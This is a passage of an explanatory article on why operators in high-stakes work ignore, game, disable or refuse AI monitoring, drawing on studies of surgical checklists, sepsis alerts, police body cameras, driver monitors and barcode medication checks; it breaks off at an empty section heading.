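# Why operators resist or sabotage AI monitoring in high-stakes work

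## What AI monitoring of operators is and how people resist it

AI monitoring uses sensors and a trained model to observe operators, people whose own actions at work can directly harm others, such as surgeons, nurses, train drivers, truckers, pilots and police officers. The system produces alerts, scores or records. Employers install cameras, microphones and motion sensors in the hope of catching mistakes before they hurt someone, or of learning from them afterwards. Many operators accept the tools, but others ignore the warnings, comply only on paper, switch the tools off or decline to work near them. Where they do, a hospital or railway that has paid for monitoring may gain little safety.

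Employers monitored workers electronically long before they had AI. Kalischko and Riedl (2021), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace*, review research going back to the 1980s, when studies focused mostly on call centres and the standard definition was the "computerized collection, storage, analysis, and reporting of information about employees' productive activities". They distinguish monitoring of a whole organisation, a department, a team and an individual, and note that workers have less privacy the more closely the data can be tied to one person. A camera in a truck cab monitors an individual, while a recorder in an operating room monitors a small team. Much of the evidence on why people resist monitoring comes from older systems that didn't use a trained model, so it only partly applies to AI monitoring.

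### One safety check, from sensor to consequence

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Teams using it pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room to confirm aloud details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count. AI monitoring of these checks has six linked parts: a sensor, a model, an alert or score, a stored record, a reviewer and a consequence. The people being monitored can intervene at each one.

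At Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, the sensor was the OR Black Box, which records operating-room video and sound, the patient's vital signs and data from surgical equipment. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) used it to study 45 gynaecological operations in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*. The recorder ran only with written consent, which staff and patients gave beforehand. People can intervene at the sensor by withholding consent, staying out of view or stopping the device.

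In Copenhagen, three researchers scored the video themselves, without a model. In *A knowledge-driven framework for surgical safety check integration using speech recognition*, Shi, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a system that automates the scoring. Microphones pick up the team's speech. One model transcribes it, another compares each voice with samples that staff recorded in advance, and a set of rules then tests whether the right person has said the right thing at the right pause. At this point, operators can change what they say. A surgeon who recites "left eye" without looking at the patient gives the model the same input as one who has looked.

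The system then prompts the team. If the surgeon says "right eye" and the schedule lists the left, it raises an alert. Only the surgeon is allowed to confirm the eye, so if a nurse confirms the left eye, the system marks the item "uncertain" and the team has to repeat it. In tests, most of them in simulated operating rooms, the system verified checklist items with 93.8% accuracy. After an alert, the team can stop and check, answer it with a reason, or ignore it.

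The system that Shi and colleagues built automatically stores a record of every event. At Rigshospitalet, the circulating nurse ticks the items on a computer screen, so an operator controls the official record. Møller and colleagues compared that record with video. According to the ticks, teams completed 89% of items, compared with 47% on the video. The ticks also showed that team members introduced themselves in 43 of the 45 operations, when they did so in only 3.

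Some of the gap came from the scoring rules rather than false entry. The researchers credited an item only if somebody said it aloud at the correct pause. Staff checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but they did so silently. They also counted sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before closing the wound. That was too early to earn credit, so only 42% of the final pauses were credited with the count. A speech model applying the same rules would have withheld credit for the same items.

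Once a record exists, a supervisor, safety committee or researcher reviews it. The review may lead to coaching, a new procedure, discipline or no action. Even at this stage, an operator can dispute a score or ask for a second opinion on the video. A union can also bargain in advance over who may review records and what consequences may follow.

### Live alerts and recorded review

The prompt about the wrong eye is a live alert, a warning the operator receives during the work. The Copenhagen study used recorded review, the examination of stored video, audio or sensor data afterward. A live alert can help the patient on the table, but it interrupts people at a busy moment and leaves them little time to judge whether it is right. Reviewers have time to replay the scene and consider what else was happening in the room, but any correction will benefit only later patients.

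*AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (Mascagni, Sharan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop in which the same surgical data are used for prompts during the operation and structured feedback to the surgeon afterward. Trucking fleets had something similar before AI. In *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2017) followed 315 vehicles at two companies for about two years. According to *There’s a Great Way to Help Fleet Drivers Adopt Safer Driving Practices*, an account of the research by the business association CBIA, the device saved video of the 15 seconds before and after its accelerometers detected hard braking or a swerve. Some drivers got a flashing light on the dashboard, and others got one-on-one coaching from a supervisor. NIOSH, the US agency for occupational safety research, concluded that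 such devices can reduce risky driving when employers pair them with coaching based on the video.

These trucks carried an accelerometer, which measures the vehicle, and a driver-facing camera, which films a person, and drivers may feel differently about the two. Operating rooms have a similar split. The surgeon needs the camera inside the patient's abdomen to operate, while a ceiling camera is there to film the team. But video from inside the abdomen can also be used to assess the surgeon. Reviewers of ordinary gallbladder videos have checked whether surgeons fully exposed the anatomy before cutting, as surgical guidelines recommend. Mascagni and colleagues report that surgeons had done this correctly in 9% to 16% of operations.

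### What AI changes

Until recently recorded review meant that a person watched a small sample. In a year-long trial in London, 814 police officers made 48,281 body-camera recordings, 12,212 hours in all, and according to Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, police review of such footage is selective and follows complaints or incidents. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, puts the share that anyone reviews at often under 5% in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*. He is testing Truleo, a product that analyses the audio of every recording in nearly real time. (Arnold Ventures, which funds his research, has also given money to Truleo.)

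AI monitoring now scores footage of routine traffic stops that no supervisor would ever have opened. Advocates of body cameras have always counted on something like this. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, the report of the Arizona trial, treats officers' belief that somebody will review the footage as a precondition for any effect on their conduct. The prospect of review also worries the officers, who told White's team that they feared a "gotcha" moment.

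A system that scores every recording can still score some of them wrongly. In *OmniEye*, Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) ran a model over 1,000 recordings from the police department in Rochester, New York, cut into 17,096 half-minute windows. The model sorted each window as boring, possibly interesting or essential to watch, and also rated how unusual it was. Two trained people labelled 500 of the windows without seeing the model's output, and they disagreed widely. One thought 278 were worth reviewing and the other 59. The ranking still helped. The more inclusive annotator rated 60% of the 25 most unusual windows as high priority, against 18% of the whole sample. But a reviewer who skipped everything the model called boring would have missed 147 of that annotator's 278. The team therefore uses the categories to decide what to watch first and leaves nothing out. The department has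 not yet put the system into daily use.

Other tests found errors that an officer would have good reason to resent, and that justify some distrust of these tools. On 27 British recordings, the best system that Mustafa and Husain tried attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the footage. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) describes research in which models failed in one case out of four to identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

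### Four forms of resistance, and what resembles them

Ignoring means not responding to a working monitor's output. Gaming means getting the monitor to register compliance without meeting the purpose of the rule. Disabling means stopping a monitor from sensing, recording or warning. Refusal means openly declining to work under a monitor, alone or through a union, grievance or lawsuit. Refusal is public by definition, disabling usually leaves a gap in the data, and ignoring leaves an alert with no response after it. Gaming is the hardest to find because the record shows compliance.

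Other behavior can look the same as resistance in monitoring data. An honest error is a slip or misunderstanding by someone who meant to comply. A workaround departs from the prescribed procedure to get the work done when the procedure or the tool obstructs it. In a justified override, the operator understands the alert, has good reason to act against it given the facts available at the time, and does so openly. Telling these apart usually requires knowing what the person knew and intended, which sensor data alone rarely show.

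Whether behavior counts as gaming also depends on the rule's purpose. Truleo automatically emails officers praise after an encounter it rates as highly professional, and White told Arnold Ventures that the Arizona officers know very well what they can say to earn it. Some of them now explain more to the people they stop. If the explanations are real, the rule has achieved its purpose, whatever the motive. An officer who rattled off the rewarded phrases to a driver who could not follow them would be gaming the rule.

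The following cases are invented.

| Case | Classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A train driver hears a drowsiness warning, knows what it means and drives on without responding. | Ignoring | The monitor worked and got no answer. |
| A nurse ticks every checklist item before the team has paused, to save time. | Gaming | The record shows a check that has not happened. |
| Pilots tell their airline that they will not fly with a new cockpit camera and file a grievance. | Refusal | They decline openly and through a formal channel. |
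| A police officer running towards a fight forgets to start her camera. | Honest error | She meant to record. |
| A surgeon gets a wrong-side alert, finds that the schedule is out of date, confirms the side with the patient's scans, tells the team why and goes on. | Justified override | He answered the alert with evidence. |
| A nurse silences a monitor for the rest of an operation because its repeated false alarms drown out the anaesthetist. | Disabling and workaround | She stopped the warnings, and did it to get the work done. |

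The last case needs both labels because "disabling" describes what she did and "workaround" describes why. Her action also removed any true alarm that might have come later in the operation, but her reason points to a fault in the tool that the hospital could repair. Whether the hospital should also discipline her depends on its just culture policy, which spares honest error but holds people to account for reckless or deliberate violations.

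### How researchers measure use

The simplest measure of use is exposure, meaning the hours recorded or the share of incidents during which a camera ran. London officers switched their cameras on for 12,212 hours, but that total doesn't measure whether anybody watched the footage. Measuring how operators respond is closer to the purpose of monitoring. This means counting how many alerts they answered and, ideally, recording what they did beyond pressing a button. The raw number of alerts is a poor substitute because it can fall when driving becomes safer or when something blocks a sensor's view.

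Even for a single checklist, a hospital could truthfully report very different rates of use depending on the measure it chose. Møller and colleagues scored compliance (whether the pause took place at the right time), quality (the share of items completed) and engagement (the share of people present who stopped other tasks and paid attention). Compliance was 100% for the first two pauses and 80% for the last, while quality was 47% and engagement 76%.

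Monitoring is meant to improve outcomes, which are harder to change. In the Arizona trial, two police departments randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. Use of force fell significantly in one department, but the combined result was sensitive to correction for multiple comparisons. Officers with Truleo also earned more ratings of high professionalism, though the difference was not statistically significant. Truleo itself produces those ratings, so an officer who learns the wording could raise them without treating anyone better, a weakness that counts of force and complaints do not share. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials of AI auditing in two large US agencies. It found fewer substandard interactions in a department under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform agreement, and more interactions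 that were highly professional in an agency without outside oversight.

Attitude surveys record what people think of a monitor or, at best, what they say they do with it, so they don't measure resistance itself. Møller and colleagues describe a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario in which self-reported use of the surgical checklist was 98%, but complications and deaths did not fall. Critics objected that self-reports tend to overstate use, and without observation nobody could tell whether the checklist had failed or teams had only said they used it. Approval of a monitor can also be a misleading guide to behavior. In *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, an interview study of fatigue among truck drivers, 33 participants described how electronic monitors and work diaries might help with rest and compliance, and nobody raised a concern about privacy. However, the interviews did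 not count how often drivers pulled over after a warning.

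## Ignoring: why alerts go unanswered

Operators often leave alerts unanswered because they have learned from experience that similar alerts are usually wrong. Safety monitors look for rare events, and when an event is rare enough, even an accurate detector produces more false alarms than true ones.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 cases, and 1% of them, or 100, are real emergencies. Its sensitivity, the share of emergencies that set off an alert, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of harmless cases that set off no alert, is 95%. The monitor catches 90 emergencies and misses 10. The other 9,900 cases are harmless, but 5% of them trigger an alert anyway, which makes 495 false alerts. The operator gets 585 alerts in all, and 90 of them, about 15%, are right. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value:

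(prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

With a specificity of 99%, false alerts fall from 495 to 99, and about 48% of alerts are right. Improving sensitivity hardly helps, since a monitor that caught all 100 emergencies but kept its 95% specificity would be right in only 17% of its alerts. Prevalence also matters a great deal. If 5% of cases were emergencies, about 49% of the original monitor's alerts would be right. A tool that works well in intensive care can therefore be a nuisance on a quieter ward, even though its manufacturer could truthfully call it 95% accurate in both.

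Real systems come close to these figures. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. The model, made by Epic, a US maker of electronic health records, ran at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston without showing staff its alerts. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalizations. The model's sensitivity was 62% and its specificity was 87.6%. Of the patients it flagged, 14.5% developed sepsis, which is about six false alerts for each true one.

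### The cry-wolf effect

After enough false alarms, people respond late or not at all, even to true ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley identify false alarms as a common cause of disuse, their term for neglecting or underusing automation. Disuse includes ignoring warnings and also muting them, as someone had done with the alerter in one of the locomotives that collided at Chase, Maryland, in 1987.

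Misuse, the opposite error, is relying on automation too much. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) note in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that operators often make both errors, so persuading staff to trust a monitor more isn't enough.

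Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Abuse can lead to disuse. They argue that false alarms often arise because designers didn't consider how rare the event was when they traded false alarms against misses. A nurse who ignores a badly tuned alert is partly reacting to a threshold someone else chose.

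Some researchers go further and argue that a sufficiently unreliable aid is worse than none, because people waste time checking it or follow it when it is wrong. Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007) and estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability. Reliability here usually means the share of all cases that the aid gets right. By that measure, the monitor in the example above is 95% reliable, although 85% of its alerts are false. A hospital therefore can't use the 70% figure to decide whether to keep an alert for a rare event. It has to know how many alerts its staff receive, how many are right and how much work each check takes.

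### Alarm fatigue and drug warnings

Hospital staff call the cry-wolf effect alarm fatigue or alert fatigue. Much of the evidence is about prescription warnings, which mostly come from fixed rules rather than trained models. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which clinicians overrode (dismissed without following) between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. A pop-up interrupts a doctor in the same way whether a rule or a model produced it, so the habit of overriding alerts probably carries over to AI monitoring, though the percentages may differ because they depend on how good the alerts are.

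According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false positives can make overriding alerts a habit, and clinicians then overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes research in British hospitals that is consistent with this. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. But the study compared different nurses at one point in time and relied partly on self-reports. Nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients and less time.

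One large academic hospital had an average of 48 alerts per admission, and reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the alert system and brought it back with stricter criteria. Alert volume fell by 75%, and clinicians accepted the new version more readily. The hospital changed both the number and the quality of alerts, so it's unclear which mattered more.

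### Sepsis predictions

Sepsis alerts monitor patients, but they also create a record of whether the clinician responded. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a 2021 validation on 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct. Epic released a new version in 2022, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old one in August 2025.

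Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and it outperformed the old model at all four. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. But the new model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can trigger many alerts. For every case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts.

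Mass General Brigham, another large health system, ran the new model silently before deciding whether to use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that at a threshold low enough to catch 82.4% of cases, 11.4% of flags were correct, so staff would have had to check 8.7 patients to find one with sepsis. Under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, with the threshold chosen in the same way, only 6.8% of flags were correct, so doctors who disagree about what counts as sepsis will also disagree about how often the model is wrong.

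Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts. They estimate that an eight-hour silence after each alert would substantially reduce the volume, though the remaining alerts would be no more accurate. Silencing looked riskier at Tufts, where Tuttle and colleagues scored the model hour by hour on how well it told higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An eight-hour silence cut the score from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alerts suppressed later ones that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis. Unlike the other four systems, Tufts had not tuned the model to its own patients, so the loss might be smaller elsewhere.

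Even a correct alert can be useless if the doctor already knows about the problem. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) surveyed trainee doctors at a Penn State hospital about an older, rule-based sepsis alert that popped up when they opened a patient's chart. Of the 80 respondents who knew of the alert, 62.5% complained of alert fatigue and 45% didn't know how to suppress it. Among the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful, 75% said the alert fired on patients without sepsis, and 69% said it fired on patients already under treatment, which a validation study can count as a success. Only 92 of the 673 trainees invited answered the survey, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to reply. Still, clinicians in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical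 Decision Support* also rarely found that sepsis pop-ups were accurate or gave them new information.

Clinicians don't always ignore these alerts. At five hospitals using a machine-learning sepsis alert called TREWS, they evaluated almost 90% of alerts, more than half of them within an hour, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. The TREWS researchers put the usual response rate for such systems at 6% to 45%. Clinicians kept checking even though they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The cry-wolf effect may depend on how often alerts are false, and 38% is much better than 15%, although a clinician's confirmation is not the same measure as a later diagnosis from the records.

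### Whether answering helps patients

When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate among patients with sepsis was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they did not. But the clinicians' responses were not randomised, and a ward with enough staff to answer alerts promptly may also give better care in other ways.

The SCREEN trial introduced a sepsis alert to hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not AI. According to a summary by the website Critical Care Reviews, nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alert for more than 70% of the patients who triggered it. Yet only 14% of those patients had a lactate blood test, which helps to assess sepsis, within 12 hours, compared with 10% on wards where the alert stayed hidden. Among all 60,055 patients, the death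 rate was 3.2% with the alert and 3.1% without it, but after adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert. Some harms, including a bowel infection linked to antibiotics, became more common.

Studies of AI alerts are mostly favourable but seldom randomised. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one randomised trial in a Thai hospital. With a machine-learning alert, 68.4% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* compares one health system before and after it showed Epic's sepsis predictions to clinicians. Afterwards, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. Recorded sepsis also became less common, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference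 to the alert.

Hospitals can also send the alert to someone with fewer competing tasks. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system that automatically calls the rapid response team, which comes to the bedside when a patient deteriorates. The hospital recorded more calls and fewer deaths. This design prevents the bedside clinician from ignoring the alert, but it would wear out the response team if most of the calls were false.

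### Why Subaru owners leave their monitors on

Driver monitoring has a higher acceptance rate than most hospital alerts, at least among people who can switch it off. In August 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, published a survey of 3,475 Subaru owners. Their cars had DriverFocus, an infrared camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head and beeps at signs of distraction or drowsiness. *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) found that 87% drove with it on every time or most times, although it usually comes on by default when the car starts. Of those who used it at least occasionally, 64% agreed that it encouraged them to drive more safely, and 19% believed an alert had helped them avoid a crash.

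About 4% of owners with a driver profile had turned the monitor off in their settings. Of the 133 who explained why, 41% mentioned too many alerts, 40% annoyance, 21% distraction and only 8% privacy. The alerts also annoyed 41% of regular users, so annoyance alone didn't make people give up. Among those who used the monitor sometimes or less, 67% found the alerts annoying and half thought they came too soon.

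Some of the alerts that drivers resented were probably correct. Of the drivers who had received a distraction alert, 43% felt they had not been distracted most or all of the times it happened. Asked what they had been doing, 52% mentioned changing lanes. But the system suspends distraction warnings while the turn signal is on, so many of them had probably not signalled. Another 37% had been looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls, which is the kind of distraction the system is meant to catch. Cox and colleagues suggest that dealers explain which behaviors trigger an alert. Drowsiness warnings had a worse record. Of the drivers who had received one, 81% had at some point been warned when they didn't feel drowsy, and 12% when they were about to fall asleep.

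These results come from private motorists and may not carry over to truckers or train drivers. The motorists bought their own cars, and they have no fleet manager who might review their alerts or discipline them for switching the camera off. Privacy may matter far more to an operator whose employer keeps the record. The sample is also unusual, since only 1.7% of the owners Subaru emailed completed the survey, and 69% of those were over 60. People that age tend to be less distracted when driving and so may trigger fewer alerts.

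The form of an alert also affects whether people respond to it. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reports that researchers inspecting vehicles for another study found visual speed warnings switched on in 71% of them and audible ones in only 14%. Visual warnings are easier to tolerate but also easier to miss, so a high activation rate doesn't guarantee that drivers respond.

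### Telling sound judgement from neglect

An alert can be worth checking even when most alerts are false. A check is justified when the chance that the alert is right, multiplied by the harm a response would prevent, exceeds the harm the check does by taking up time. If about 15% of alerts are right, the harm prevented has to be about 6.5 times the harm done. A possible death from sepsis easily outweighs five minutes at the bedside. But five minutes for each of the 585 alerts in the example adds up to almost 49 hours, 41 of them on false alerts, and that time comes from other patients. With 99% specificity, the checks would take less than 16 hours. Skipping some checks on a busy shift can be reasonable, particularly if another patient needs urgent help.

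A doctor's record of correct dismissals doesn't show whether they considered the alerts either. A doctor who dismissed all 585 alerts unread would be right 495 times, or 85% of the time. Comparing how often the doctor dismisses true and false alerts is more useful. Someone who looks at the patient should dismiss false alerts much more often than true ones, while someone who clicks by habit will dismiss both at about the same rate. This comparison requires many alerts, so it can reveal a pattern of neglect but can't show whether a doctor neglected a particular alert.

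For a single case, the reviewer can look for signs that the clinician considered the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines a prompt about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts and had to choose a reason. The most common reason was that they would repeat the measurement, and the reviewer can check the record for a second reading. If there isn't one, the clinician may have chosen that reason because it was the quickest to click. Other clinicians wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the recommended drug, which is a good reason to override that the reviewer can also verify.

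The reviewer should also examine the alert. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that prompts doctors to verify a new patient's home medications, but fires if they open the task before the pharmacist has finished. If nearly everyone dismisses an alert like this, the alert is probably at fault. Neglect is more plausible when one clinician ignores alerts that colleagues with similar patients and workloads answer.

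At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss a true alert when the patient's illness was complex or looked unlike typical sepsis. Hindsight makes these dismissals harder to assess, because the diagnosis may seem obvious to a reviewer who knows how the case ended. The reviewer has to judge the decision on what the clinician could see at the time.

Suppose two nurses dismiss sepsis alerts, and both patients turn out to have sepsis. One nurse misjudged the case after looking in on her patient, finding normal vital signs and noting a time to check again. The other neglected the alert, closing it within a second as she had closed the previous forty. A reviewer should still check how many of those forty were false. If nearly all were, retuning the system with help from the staff who receive its alerts will probably prevent more missed cases than disciplining the second nurse.

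## Gaming: meeting the measure and missing its purpose

Gaming is possible because a monitor rarely measures the thing its owner cares about. A hospital wants nurses to have clean hands, so it counts how often they use the soap dispenser. A carmaker wants drivers to watch the road, so it measures the force of their hands on the steering wheel. Each measurement is a proxy for the real goal and is easier to record. An operator can improve the score by doing the intended work or by producing only the signal being measured. Once the score brings rewards or punishments, people have a reason to choose whichever is easier.

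### Goodhart's law in numbers

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The idea became known as Goodhart's law, and people now usually put it more simply: once managers turn a measure into a target, it stops measuring well.

Suppose the nurses at a hospital give 10,000 doses of medicine a month. They scan the barcode on the patient's wristband before 7,000 of them, which prevents any mix-up. One in 300 of the 3,000 unchecked doses goes to the wrong patient, so the hospital has 10 such errors a month. Managers then set a target of scanning before 95% of doses. The nurses record 9,500 scans, but 4,000 of these are of barcode copies kept somewhere other than the patient's wrist. Only 5,500 doses now get a real check, and the other 4,500 produce 15 errors. The recorded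 scan rate has risen from 70% to 95%, while errors have gone up by half. The managers have also lost information, because the gaps in the old record showed them where checks were missing.

A target could still leave the hospital better off, despite some gaming. If only 500 of the 9,500 scans were fake, 9,000 doses would get a real check and errors would fall to about three a month. Real hospitals set goals this high. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a unit that wanted every nurse to scan both the wristband and the medication label at least 95% of the time.

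### Hand washing under electronic monitoring

Monitoring a proxy can do a lot of good, at least for a while. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2017) followed 71 hospital units for up to three and a half years. More than 5,200 nurses and other caregivers wore radio badges, and the system logged whether they used a soap or sanitiser dispenser when they entered a patient's room. The units started monitoring at different times, which helped the researchers separate its effect from general trends in hand washing.

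UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that daily dispenser use per bed rose 62% when tracking began, from 28.4 to 46. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) gives the gain as a rise in compliance from about 40% to about 55%. Dispenser use kept rising until the 20th month, then declined. After three years it was back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above its level before tracking. Monitoring helped least in the units where patients most needed it, because units that began with good habits gained more than units with poor ones.

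Staats and colleagues counted nine units that later stopped monitoring individuals, and hand washing in those units fell below the level before monitoring. RFID Journal reports that compliance there was about 46% before monitoring and 44% after it ended. UCLA Anderson Review reports a steeper fall in dispenser use, from 35 a day to 28.4.

Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests that monitoring crowded out the caregivers' own motives for washing their hands, so when it stopped they had neither reason to do it. She acknowledges in Washington University in St. Louis' *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance* that the data can't test this. Staff may instead have concluded that management no longer cared. Hospitals also tended to stop monitoring when their budgets ran out, and a unit short of money may have had other problems.

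It is hard to know how much of the original gain was gaming. The system recorded dispenser use, which doesn't prove that people cleaned their hands properly, and the researchers analysed the manufacturer's data without visiting the hospitals. But if caregivers had used the dispensers only to raise the count, use should have returned to its old level once monitoring stopped. It fell below that level, which suggests that monitoring had also changed something else. The badges involved no trained model, but a model that counted dispenser use from video could be gamed in the same way.

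### Drivers who learn the timing

People game a measure for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. A driver who answers an attention reminder and goes back to his phone is doing what he wants. A nurse whose scanner has stopped working is trying to give a patient a drug on time. A dispatcher who tells drivers to sign out of a safety app wants more packages delivered, and the drivers may gain nothing from it.

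Drivers are the simplest case. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove a Model 3 for a month. Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. At the time, Tesla monitored drivers with a single sensor, which measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected none, the car displayed a reminder, then increasingly insistent warnings. As a last resort, it slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

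The volunteers drove a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. In the seconds around each reminder, drivers looked away from the road, did other things and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also took their hands off again sooner once a reminder stopped. They had learned how to stop a reminder and how long they had before it escalated, so the drop in escalations alone would wrongly suggest that they had become much more attentive.

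Tesla's design was partly responsible. About half the warnings went to drivers who had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough for the sensor to detect, so even compliant drivers learned to make a token movement. The study was very small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

In a companion study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with a similar system. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the automation on than off, and in two of the three groups the distraction grew over the month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier experiment with the Volvo system, in which the likelihood that a driver would seem disengaged more than doubled over a month of use.

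None of these volunteers had an employer reading the record. A trucker whose job depended on the number of escalations would have a stronger reason to learn the timing, but would also have more to lose if a reviewer watched the video. Tesla's steering sensor was much cruder than the cameras that now track drivers' eyes, so for AI monitoring the result is mainly a warning about how quickly people adapt.

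### Barcodes that won't scan

Nurses usually bypass barcode checks to save time, often because the equipment has slowed them down. Before giving a drug, the nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the drug's label, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched and interviewed nurses, sat in on staff meetings and analysed a month of computer logs covering more than 300,000 doses.

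A study of barcode checks on medication identified 15 types of workaround and 31 causes. Some nurses skipped a scan or a visual check. Others recorded a drug as given before the patient had taken it, or scanned a copy of the patient's barcode. According to the logs, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medications and 4.2% of patients.

Patients had chewed, soaked or lost their wristbands. Scanner batteries died, and some computer carts didn't fit into patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see alerts about the wrong patient. Some drug barcodes were unreadable because a label reminding staff to scan the barcode covered them. Of the 31,772 medication overrides that the researchers could classify, nurses attributed 24,620 to a barcode that wouldn't scan. A nurse in a hurry might well choose that explanation, but the researchers saw many of the faults themselves.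 They found no malice behind any of the 15 types, and they doubted that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help.

Workload matters too. van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, sent observers on medication rounds in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the observers were recording. Nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of 5,793 doses. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when a ward had six or more patients per nurse as when it had five or fewer. The nurses' experience made no significant difference. Wards with more patients per nurse may differ in other ways, but the result makes carelessness a less convincing explanation, since the same nurse may have time to scan on one shift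 and not on another.

The problems have outlasted the equipment that Koppel and colleagues studied. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a more recent review of qualitative research, still lists missing barcodes, unreliable devices and systems that don't fit the way nurses work.

A nurse who scans a copy of a barcode because the wristband is unreadable is using a workaround, but she is also gaming the record, which now shows a bedside check that never happened. Her motive matters when the hospital decides how to respond to her, but the next patient may get the wrong drug whatever her motive was. The check is worth protecting. Over one year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently responded to 23,828 alerts by changing the drug or the patient instead of overriding the warning, or nearly four alerts for every 1,000 scans.

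### What factory workers were hiding

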